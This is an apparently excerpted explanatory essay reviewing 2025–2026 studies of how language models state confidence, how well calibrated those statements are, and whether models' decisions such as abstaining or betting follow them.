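### Ways to get a confidence from a model

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a language model is to ask for one. Researchers add a request to the question, such as "give the probability that your answer is correct, from 0 to 100", or offer a list of phrases from "very low" to "very high". This works with any model, including commercial ones whose inner workings are private.

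A second way is to read the model's token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every possible next token. If a question has four options and the model gives "B" a probability of 70%, researchers can take 70% as its confidence in B. In a variant called P(True), they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability it gives the word "true".

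Token probabilities can mislead when several wordings are right. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, point out that a model translating a sentence may divide its probability between synonyms. If two good translations of a word get 45% each, the 45% comes from that split and doesn't indicate doubt about either translation.

A third way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times, let the wording of its answers vary randomly, and count how often the same answer comes up. Eight matching answers out of ten would give a confidence of 80%. This requires ten answers instead of one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will get a confidence of 100%.

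Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) summarize research from 2022 to 2024 in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. Researchers found that token probabilities were well calibrated in models trained only to continue text, but much less so after models were further trained as chat assistants. Chat assistants' stated percentages were better calibrated than their token probabilities, but still usually too high.

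Most of these studies use two measures. For *calibration error*, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. For *discrimination*, they calculate the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 50% means the confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and 100% means it separates them perfectly.

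### Mostly 90, 95 and 100

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models about 3,100 questions on academic subjects, primary-school maths and common misconceptions, and asked them to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Two of the models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are commercial, and the other four are open models that anyone can download.

| Model | Most common report | Share of the three most common | Distinct values used | Discrimination |
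|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42% of answers) | 85% | 21 | 88% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 78% | 28 | 84% |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 (51%) | 89% | 19 | 82% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (39%) | 82% | 24 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 92% | 17 | 79% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 (56%) | 90% | 15 | 74% |

About nine in ten of these models' confidence reports were multiples of five, which survey respondents also favour. The reports were still informative, because right answers tended to get higher numbers than wrong ones, and a model can make that distinction with only a few values.

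Calibration was worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on only 79% of the answers it gave a confidence of 100, and GPT-5.2 on 85% of those it gave 95. These figures may make every model look more overconfident than it is. Dai and Wang also report that GPT-5.2 solved just 78% of the primary-school maths problems, which seems too low for such a model, so the marking may have rejected some correct answers. The counts of distinct values don't depend on the marking.

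Clustering also makes calibration error harder to measure. When most reports are 90, 95 or 100, the measured error depends on which reports are grouped together. For the same answers and reports on the academic questions, GPT-5.2's error was 8.2 percentage points with groups of equal width and 5.1 points with groups holding equal numbers of answers.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale. For each scale, they estimated how much of the information available from a model's skill was in its reports, where 1 means all of it. The average over the six models and a smaller one was 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.77 from 0 to 10, 0.82 from 0 to 20, 0.77 from 0 to 50 and 0.76 from 0 to 100. Every model did best on the scale from 0 to 20.

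That scale has 21 options, the same as the number of multiples of five from 0 to 100, so switching to it lost hardly any of the precision the models had been using. A likely reason for the improvement is that 90 and 95 become 18 and 19, which aren't round numbers. In Llama 4 Maverick, the token probability on multiples of five fell from 92% to 67% with the change of scale.

The models adapted badly to unusual scales:

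- When 60 stood for no confidence and 100 for certainty, reports stayed near the top. The share of available information that came through fell for every model, in GPT-5.2's case from 0.92 to 0.69.
- On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of reports fell clearly outside the permitted range. Between 58% and 68% were multiples of five, although only 7 of the 36 permitted numbers are.

A model that only converted an internal estimate to the scale it was given would not do this. The numbers seem to come partly from a tendency to write round numbers, which the models presumably learned from their training text.

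### Phrases instead of numbers

If round numbers are part of the problem, phrases might work better. Marashian and colleagues had two open models, Aya 23 and Llama 3 70B, translate English into five languages and then rate how certain they were of every word in the translation. The models weren't told whose translation it was. In one version they gave each word a number from 0 to 1. In another they chose from six phrases ranging from "very uncertain" to "very certain", which the researchers converted into evenly spaced numbers.

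The phrases cut calibration error from 26 to 12 points for Aya and from 24 to 9 points for Llama. But with phrases, Llama was only slightly better at finding the wrong words and Aya was worse, and both were poor at it with either method. The stated confidence also had little or no correlation with the token probabilities, so at least one of the two measures must be a bad guide to whatever the model has in place of a credence.

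A small open model, Qwen3-4B, showed a larger difference. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave it short puzzles. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the model had to complete a sentence about whether the pencil was in the blue box. On 300 puzzles that didn't give enough information to settle the matter, it wrongly expressed certainty in words 14% of the time. When it could answer "I don't know", it failed to do so 27% of the time. Asked for a number from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain), it gave 5 in 80% of cases.

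The comparison is slightly biased against numerical scores. The researchers counted any score below 5 as uncertain, and they asked how confident the model was "about the answer to the yes/no question" without having it give an answer. A person might reasonably write 5 to mean that she is certain the puzzle can't be solved. Still, a listener who received only the number would usually have been misled.

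### Frontier models and one human

Most of the strongest evidence on how accurate commercial models' stated confidence is comes from questions chosen to make them fail. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter were about objects being moved, a quarter were calculations, and a quarter asked for a particular word from a well-known book. The rest had answers that were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

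Each model answered every question three times. A human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. The table shows some of the results. The fourth column gives the Brier score that each would have got by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, as Ines did when she gave 50% to all ten predictions.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating overall accuracy | Calibration error |
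|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 6.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 8.6 points |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 5.3 points |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 6.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 9.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 19.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 34.4 points |

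ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also depends on discrimination and on how many answers are right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same score for different reasons. Gemini answered more questions correctly. Opus improved by 0.079 on what it would have got by always stating its overall accuracy, compared with 0.040 for Gemini, so its confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

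The human did best on that comparison, with an improvement of 0.103. But this was only one person, and the four category scores reported for the volunteer average 66% instead of 70.5%, so at least one of the figures is wrong. With just 200 questions, differences of a hundredth or two between the top models mean little.

At the other end, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better if it had stated 55% every time. Nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and the answers in the higher range were often wrong. Five of the 15 models scored worse than someone who guesses at random and always states 25%, which scores 0.1875.

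On the unknowable questions, models usually gave 25%, which the instructions had given as the number for guessing among four options. A question about a medieval king's murder doesn't come with a number like that. The models answered the unknowable questions correctly much more often than one time in four, so the better models were underconfident on them.

### The same answer from somebody else

A chat assistant's confidence also depends on who seems to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in multiple-choice questions either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. Its confidence should have been the same in both cases because the evidence was identical.

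Across six open models, stated percentages averaged 18 points higher when an answer appeared as the model's own than when the same answer appeared as the other speaker's. The gap was 27 points for phrases and 16 for P(True). In GPT-5.2, a commercial model, the gaps were 11 points for percentages, 22 for phrases and 8 for P(True). The open models' 18-point gap is more than four times the difference between 50% and 54%.

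The numbers were also inconsistent with each other. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the open models' totals averaged between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own replies, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for the model's confidence in it, because this reduced calibration error. But three quarters of the options in the main experiment were wrong, so anything that lowers stated confidence will tend to reduce the error. The method may be useful for correcting overconfidence without helping to tell right answers from wrong ones.

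### An internal signal that doesn't reach the report

Small open models can be much worse at stating confidence than the frontier models. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated close to the maximum confidence on 97.7% of them but got only 57% right. The discrimination of its stated confidence was 55%, barely better than chance, compared with 70% for the spread of its token probabilities at the start of the answer and about 80% for an estimate that Cacioli extracted from its internal calculations.

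Researchers extract such an estimate with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the model's state at a given stage of its calculations. They choose the weights so that the sum predicts, say, whether the answer will be right. The weights define a direction in the space of possible states, and the further the model's state lies along that direction, the more likely the answer is to be right.

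Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for two such directions in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. To find the first, they asked each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of right answers. In one model, the probe's estimates correlated with the actual shares at 0.80. To find the second, they trained another probe to predict the model's stated confidence.

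They compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposites. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every stage. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so the direction that predicts accuracy and the one that predicts stated confidence were about as similar as two random directions would be.

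Miao and Ungar then tried steering, which means shifting a model's internal state by a chosen amount along a particular direction while it writes. They used a direction associated with high stated confidence in Llama 3.1 8B, and could move the model's average stated confidence on maths problems anywhere from 18% to 86%. This suggests that the direction affects stated confidence rather than merely correlating with it.

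Finally, the researchers used the first probe to estimate a model's chance of getting each maths problem right, then chose a steering strength meant to bring its stated confidence to that level. Calibration error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral 7B, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5 7B.

These results average 50 reports per problem, so a single report may be less accurate. A listener with access to the probe could use its estimate instead of the model's stated confidence, so steering is mainly interesting as evidence that the report can be wrong even when the model contains better information.

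Miao and Ungar go a little too far in concluding that overconfidence is a failure to read out what the model already knows. The probe's success shows that the information was in the model, but the probe learned from problems with known answers and may have picked up general signs of difficulty that the model never uses to assess itself. Nobody could check whether the same probe works on questions whose answers will never be known.

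They also report that the two signals point in nearly opposite directions when the model has to solve a problem and rate its confidence together. They attribute this to interference from reasoning. But they told the model to give its confidence before its solution, so it hadn't written any reasoning when it gave the number.

Mazzaccara and colleagues found another case in which an internal signal had little effect on the model's confidence score. They identified 20 features of Qwen3-4B's internal activity that made it write words such as "might". Strengthening these features corrected the model's wording in 32 of the 34 puzzles they tested in which it had wrongly used a word of certainty. It also changed 30 of 82 wrongly confident answers to "I don't know". But it brought only 1 of 241 wrongly confident scores below 5, because the model was already giving the 5 a probability of about 95%.

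### Training in which a wrong number has a cost

A model loses nothing by giving a bad number when someone asks for its confidence, but training can penalize it for doing so. RLCR, a method Mehul Damani and colleagues published in 2025, does this with a proper scoring rule. The model attempts many problems, and training makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence.

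A wrong answer given with 95% confidence therefore scores −0.90, while one given with 54% confidence scores −0.29. A right answer scores almost 1 at 95% and 0.79 at 54%. The model's average score is highest when the confidence it states equals its actual chance of being right.

After training, a model no longer faces a penalty for stating inaccurate confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, checked how much of the training's benefit remained in the open model Qwen3-8B. They trained it only on maths, then tested it on eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of other questions, mostly trivia and reading comprehension. For comparison, they trained another copy with rewards for right answers but no penalty for inaccurate confidence.

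| Training | Maths: discrimination | Maths: calibration error | Other questions: discrimination | Other questions: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.9% | 34.4 points | 65.7% | 46.9 points |
| Right answers only | 73.2% | 31.5 points | 64.2% | 51.5 points |
| RLCR | 82.4% | 14.5 points | 69.4% | 31.2 points |
| RLCR after preparation | 86.3% | 8.6 points | 71.3% | 18.2 points |

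Some, but far from all, of the benefit carried over to new kinds of question. RLCR improved discrimination by more than ten points on maths but by less than four on the new kinds, where calibration error was still 31 points. The model's Brier score there was 0.311 (lower is better). It was right 44% of the time, so it would have scored about 0.246 by always stating 44%. A listener would still have done better to ignore its stated confidence and rely on its average accuracy.

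RLCR also left the model's stated confidence clustered on a few high values, because the model learns only from the numbers it produces. If it gives 95% for almost every problem of some type, it hardly ever receives the higher reward that 54% would have earned. Wang and colleagues prove that training pushes the model towards or away from a number in proportion to how often the model produces it.

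The preparation in the last row of the table addresses this. Before RLCR begins, the researchers have the model answer each question 50 times and calculate the share of answers that are right. They give each right answer a confidence halfway between that share and 100%, and each wrong answer a confidence halfway between that share and 0%. If 30 of the 50 are right, the right answers get 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average over all 50 is still 60%. They then train the model on a selection of these answers in which every level of confidence is equally common.

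This roughly halved the remaining calibration error on maths. It also lowered the Brier score on the other questions to 0.232, slightly better than the 0.248 the model could have got by always stating its average accuracy. But most of the success on maths didn't carry over to those questions.

Cacioli found that leaving out examples with low stated confidence can ruin this kind of training. He trained Gemma 3 4B on examples in which the stated confidence matched how often the model had been right in ten attempts. His planned version kept only questions for which the model's most common answer was right, so the stated confidence was 95% in almost every example, and discrimination fell from 55% to 51%.

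In a second version, which he hadn't planned in advance, he used all 2,000 questions. Discrimination rose to 77% on new trivia questions but only to 62% on academic ones, and the model's accuracy on trivia fell from 57% to 50%. Nearly all its reports were either 5% or 95%. Answers given 95% were right 77% of the time and those given 5% were right 22% of the time, so a listener who knew this could substitute those figures. A listener could learn far more from these two values than from the model's reports before training, when it could have used any whole percentage.

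Wang and colleagues also tested how many values are worth having, by training the model separately with four different scales. These are the results with the preparation included:

| Scale | Options | Maths: discrimination | Maths: calibration error | Other questions: discrimination | Other questions: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high | 3 | 79.6% | 15.9 points | 67.7% | 20.3 points |
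| 0 to 9 | 10 | 84.1% | 14.1 points | 69.4% | 16.7 points |
| Steps of 5% | 21 | 86.1% | 12.1 points | 71.2% | 19.3 points |
| Steps of 1% | 101 | 86.3% | 8.6 points | 71.3% | 18.2 points |

Increasing the number of confidence options from 3 to 21 improved discrimination on maths by more than six points, but increasing it from 21 to 101 added only 0.3 points on maths and 0.1 elsewhere. The 101-option scale had the lowest calibration error on maths, though the models were trained separately, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of that advantage.

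The reward itself does little to teach a model the last digit of its confidence. Being off by a few points barely lowers the reward, as with people, and getting the answer right raises it far more than correcting that error would.

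## Whether language models act on the confidence they state

Researchers can also compare a model's stated confidence with its choices. They ask the model for a probability, then give it a decision in which the best option depends on that probability.

Suppose a model takes an exam in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and abstaining earns 0. If its chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4 points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 80%. The model should therefore answer at 90% confidence, where its expected score is half a point, but abstain at 70%, where answering would lose half a point on average. If it states 70% confidence and answers anyway, then either the 70% isn't the probability that guides its choices, or it isn't choosing to maximize its expected score.

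When a wrong answer loses λ points, the cut-off is λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 gives a cut-off of 50%, 10 gives 91%, and 100 gives 99%.

Acting on stated confidence is only as sensible as the confidence itself. If the open models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested had bet according to the confidence they stated in their replies, they would have paid an average of at least $198 for four tickets, only one of which could pay $100.

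### Penalties of up to 100 points

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set exams of this kind for ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, which is extremely hard even for experts, and from sets of graduate-level science questions and primary-school maths problems. The researchers asked for an answer and a numerical confidence, but the model could reply "ABSTAIN" instead. They told it the scoring rule, with a penalty between 0 and 100, but not the cut-off, which it had to work out from the penalty.

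The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, which is appropriate because a harsher penalty doesn't make an answer any less likely to be right. But they should have abstained more often as the penalty rose.

Up to a penalty of 5, most decisions matched the ones that the models' stated confidence called for. But six of the ten models stated an average confidence of more than 84% on Humanity's Last Exam. At a penalty of 4, where the cut-off is 80%, these models could usually match their stated confidence just by always answering. From a penalty of 10 upwards, the cut-off was above most of the stated confidences, and the share of matching decisions fell sharply.

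The table shows some results from Humanity's Last Exam for penalties (λ) of 10 or more. Scores are points divided by 1 + λ, so a wrong answer scores between −0.91 and −0.99 and a right one at most 0.09. The fourth column divides the average error that Wang and colleagues report by the share of decisions that didn't match.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched it | Average distance from the cut-off when they didn't | Actual score | Score if it had followed its stated confidence |
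|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | 46 points | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | 20 points | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | 14 points | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | 15% | 7 points | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | 5 points | −0.79 | −0.37 |

GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini acted in line with their stated confidence at similarly low rates, but the gaps differed greatly in size. GPT-4.1-mini typically answered with a stated confidence of about 90% when it needed 97%. Models' stated confidence clusters on a few round values, so rounding alone might explain a gap that small. It can't explain GPT-5-nano's gap, because that model answered with a stated confidence of about 50% when it needed more than 90%.

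All ten models would have scored better on these questions by acting on their stated confidence, which was low enough to prevent many of the losses. They would have done better still by never answering, which scores 0. Most of their confidence figures were still much too high, and GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error was 84 points.

GPT-5-nano, by contrast, was underconfident on the primary-school maths. It stated an average confidence of 81% but was right far more often than that. At the high penalties, only 2% of its decisions matched its stated confidence, and it scored slightly better than it would have by following that confidence.

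Wang and colleagues told the models to use their stated confidence in deciding whether to answer, and to abstain if it wasn't high enough. This made almost no difference, which suggests that the problem wasn't a failure to understand what the scoring was for. They conclude that the models have a deep habit of answering, but allow that a model might have some other internal probability that fits its decisions better than the one it states.

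### Thirteen decisions and one degree of belief

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single probability, inferred from some of a model's responses to a case, could predict its other responses to the same case.

In the study, nine models received 500 cases in each of three areas. In the medical cases, the model read a short patient profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the cases from Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, the model judged whether a particular player was one. In the social science cases, the model read a description of an experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

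For every case, the researchers used 16 prompts. One asked for a probability between 0 and 1, and two asked the model to choose from five phrases or five ranges. The other 13 asked for decisions. One was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented four cut-offs in three ways each. For a cut-off of 20%, for example, the model decided:

- whether to screen the patient, if it should do so when the probability of disease was at least 20%;
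- whether to screen the patient, if missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy person;
- whether to accept a bet that would gain 4 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise.

Anyone trying to do best on average should make the same decision all three times. The other cut-offs were 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that the model has a single degree of belief, *z*, about each case. The chance that it takes an action, such as screening, follows an S-shaped curve:

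log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of *z*.

They estimated α and β separately for each kind of decision, but required β to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes action more likely. Without a restriction like this, the exercise would prove little, because a single number with enough decimal places could encode any pattern of behaviour. The steeper the curve, the more the model behaves as though it had a sharp cut-off.

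For the strongest models, the researchers could infer *z* from the three probability questions and use it to predict the decisions, or the other way round. These predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one, or more flexible curves, didn't noticeably improve the predictions. The weaker models were much less predictable.

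For the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the improvement over chance that the other 15 responses gave together. If those 15 responses ranked pairs correctly 90% of the time, for example, the stated probability would do so at least 86% of the time. A strong model's stated probability is therefore a good guide to what it will do, even though the model wasn't shown the number when it decided.

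A model's decisions can be predictable and still be wrong. For example, a model told to screen patients above 20% might always use a cut-off of 40% instead. Smolin and Wilder therefore also estimated the degree of belief at which each model was equally likely to act or not. In GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they show in detail, these points were close to the cut-offs in the instructions. In Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B they were further away, and they also depended on how the choice was presented. Models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision presented another way. The researchers note that an aversion to risk could justify this, as it could in a person.

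They also tested where the number comes from by having two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each area, then give five probabilities after each passage. About half the variation in the probabilities for a single case came from which passage the model had written. So a model partly arrives at its number while reasoning, rather than starting with a fixed one for each patient. Its decisions were also easier to predict from probabilities it gave after the same passage than from those it gave after a different one.

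### A dollar for working code

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models contracts for small programming jobs. A model earned $1 if its code passed the tests and lost $1 if it failed. Each model was offered nine contracts in a row and could see its earlier successes and failures. Before each contract, it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. The researchers ran 512 such series for each model and chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them.

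The models were overconfident throughout, even after repeated failures, but they nearly always accepted when their stated chance of success was above a certain level and declined when it was below. Barkan and colleagues therefore call the decisions approximately rational given the estimates, and attribute the poor results to the estimates.

This was a lenient test of rationality. The researchers used whichever cut-off best fitted the model's decisions at each level of profit it had reached, from −$8 to $8, even though a model maximizing profit should use a cut-off of 50%. If a model accepted 95% of its contracts, a cut-off of zero would fit at least 95% of its decisions, whatever its estimates were.

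They then worked out how much each model must value money for its cut-offs to make sense. If a model with no profit needs to be 70% sure, losing a dollar must be 2.33 times as bad for it as gaining one is good, because 0.7 × 1 = 0.3 × 2.33. They found that every model preferred more money to less, as a rational agent should, but this check couldn't have failed, because any cut-off between 0 and 100% implies that each extra dollar has some positive value.

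Every model also appeared averse to risk on the implied values, although the instructions told it to maximise profit. A simpler explanation may be that the models' stated chances were too high, since a model whose 80% really means 50% is right to decline at 80%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's average stated chance of success fell only a little over the nine contracts, yet from about the fifth it accepted only around half of them, and its profits rose. It may have been discounting its own exaggerated numbers, as Nadia's manager discounts hers, or following the instruction to be more careful after failures. GPT-4.1 had the same experience but hardly changed its decisions, and roughly broke even.

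### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured consistency. A model might answer whenever its stated confidence is above 40%, whatever the penalty. Barkan and colleagues would find that it follows a cut-off perfectly. Smolin and Wilder would find its choices easy to predict, though their separate check would show that its cut-off was in the wrong place. The exam with a penalty of 10 would count every answer it gave with confidence between 40% and 91% as a mistake. The models could well have been doing something like this in all three experiments.

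The experiments also differed in whether models gave the number and the decision together. The contract models wrote both on a single line, so they could have adjusted one to match the other. Smolin and Wilder asked for them in separate prompts, so agreement there is stronger evidence that a model acts on its stated confidence. But the exam models also gave their confidence and their answer in the same reply and still ignored the penalty, so having the number at hand evidently wasn't enough to make them use it.

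Spelling out the rule may help. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told four models to choose an answer, rate their confidence and give the answer only if the rating was above a particular level. When the researchers varied that level, the models used their confidence to follow the instruction. The models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two larger open models, none of them especially strong by 2026 standards. But in the exam, the models had to work out for themselves that a penalty of 10 meant a cut-off of 91%. This difference can't be the whole explanation, since the strongest model in Smolin and Wilder's study was close to the right cut-off even when it had to work it out from a bet or a pair of costs.

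The strength of the model probably matters too. The exam included several small, cheap models and none as strong as GPT-5.6 Terra. In Smolin and Wilder's study, the weaker models followed instructions less exactly, even when the instructions stated the cut-off.

The tasks differed as well. Declining to bet on a stranger's kidneys still answers the question, whereas writing "ABSTAIN" withholds an answer, even though the instructions begin by calling the model a careful expert test-taker and developers have trained chat assistants to be helpful. Models will still abstain if the prompt encourages it strongly enough. In another part of their experiment, Kumaran and colleagues warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry, and the four models abstained often enough to study. A fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained only 4% of the time, and the researchers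 left it out of the analysis. Excluding it makes sense if the aim is to explain abstention, but it removed the model that behaved most like those in the exam.

### Standing by an answer and being right

Stated confidence can predict choices without being accurate, as it did for the overconfident programmers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared how well a model's stated confidence predicts its choices and its accuracy. The model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told that anything would follow. Kumaran later showed it the question and its answer, and it chose either to commit to the answer, which a user would then see, or to say "I don't know."

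Kumaran then measured how well the rating separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separated answers the model kept from those it withdrew. Across eight models and several sets of questions, the rating's discrimination was on average 16 points better for whether the model kept an answer than for whether the answer was right. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, token probabilities also predicted correctness better than numerical ratings did, with discrimination of 62% to 80%, compared with 51% to 68% for the ratings.

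The 16-point gap is less damning than it sounds, because a perfectly calibrated speaker could show a similar one. Suppose her credences are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and she stands by an answer whenever her credence is above a fixed level. Her credence then scores 100% at separating the answers she stands by from those she doesn't. It scores only 83% at separating right answers from wrong ones, a gap of 17 points, because some answers she is confident in are wrong and some she doubts are right.

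Kumaran tries to get round this problem by removing from the ratings whatever he could predict from the token probabilities, which he treats as the model's evidence about the answer. If the rating were only a noisy report of that evidence, he argues, the remainder should predict nothing. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, with a median discrimination of 64%, but it predicted whether the answer was correct no better than chance, with a median of 49%. He concludes that the rating partly reflects the model's readiness to commit, which is separate from its evidence.

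This doesn't quite follow, because an ordinary mistake would produce the same result. If a model wrongly takes some answers to be very likely, it will rate them higher and stand by them, but that won't make them right. The part of the rating that token probabilities don't account for would then predict the model's decision but not whether the answer is right, even though the rating was only the model's estimate of being right. The experiment shows that something other than good evidence affects both the rating and the decision, but not whether it is a disposition to commit or an error about the facts.

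Under either reading, though, a model's stated confidence of 90% gives a listener more information about whether it will stand by its answer than about whether the answer is right. For models that reason before answering, ratings also predicted decisions better than they predicted whether answers were right in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

Kumaran found a similar pattern inside Gemma 4 31B. A linear probe read the model's internal state just after it had answered, before it had been told that it would have to decide whether to keep the answer. The probe predicted that decision with a discrimination of 94%, compared with 66% for whether the answer was right. The states also fell into two separate groups, and the smaller one contained 15.7% of the answers, almost the same share as the 15.3% that the model later withdrew. A probe of the model's state before it answered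 predicted the decision with a discrimination of only 68%, so most of the readiness to keep or withdraw an answer seems to form after the model has given it.

### Changing the choice from inside the model

A model's confidence can predict its choice without causing it, since something else might cause both. To test whether confidence affects the choice, researchers have to change the model's confidence and see whether its behaviour changes too.

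Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B, using the method that earlier changed Llama's stated confidence on maths problems. They took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 confidently and 25 hesitantly, and calculated the average difference in its internal state between the two sets. Adding that difference made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more.

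It is unclear whether the researchers were changing the model's confidence or the decision itself. The model could answer 1, 2, 3 or 4, or write 5 to abstain. The researchers picked out the confident and hesitant questions by subtracting the probability of writing 5 from the probability of the model's preferred answer, so the direction they found may be partly a direction for writing 5. They also report that steering worked mainly by moving "confidence" from abstaining to the real answers, but for this model, a lower probability of writing 5 is almost the same as abstaining less.

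Kumaran's later experiment with Gemma 4 avoids much of this difficulty. He found the direction by comparing the model's internal states for answers it had rated with high and low confidence, using states from before it was told that it could withdraw answers. He also removed the part that overlapped with the direction for token probabilities. Pushing the model towards low confidence still made it withdraw more answers, but pushing it towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because it already withdrew so few.

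This is good evidence that, in at least one open model, an internal state connected with stated confidence influences what the model does. It isn't evidence that the stated number itself has any influence, and Kumaran doesn't claim that it is. A researcher could test that by changing the model's stated 90% to 60% in the conversation and seeing whether it decides differently, but none of these experiments did. The contract experiment would be an obvious place to try it, because the number came just before the decision.

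### 54% against 57%

None of these studies tests whether a model behaves differently at 54% and at 57%. Smolin and Wilder's highest cut-off was 33.3%. The odds more than double between their lowest two cut-offs, 5% and 10%, but rise by only 13% from 54% to 57%. For most of his ratings, Kumaran used phrases that each covered ten percentage points, so 54% and 57% would have been the same phrase.

The exam could easily be adapted. With a penalty of 1.25, the cut-off is 55.6%, so the expected score for answering is −0.035 points at 54% confidence and +0.033 at 57%.

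The experiment would not need to be very large. Suppose a model acts 88% of the time when its degree of belief is 60% and the cut-off is 50%. On Smolin and Wilder's curve, with a cut-off about halfway between 54% and 57%, it would act about 42% of the time at 54% and 58% of the time at 57%. Telling those rates apart would take roughly 170 decisions at each level. Few people would agree to make that many, but a program could collect them from a model in minutes.

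Questions on which the model states 54% or 57% confidence are hard to find, because it nearly always states 50, 55 or 60. A researcher could ask each question many times and select those on which its stated confidence averages 54% and those on which it averages 57%. If the model's choices differed between the two sets, it would be responding to a difference of three points. But the exact number would be the researcher's average, which the model might never have stated.
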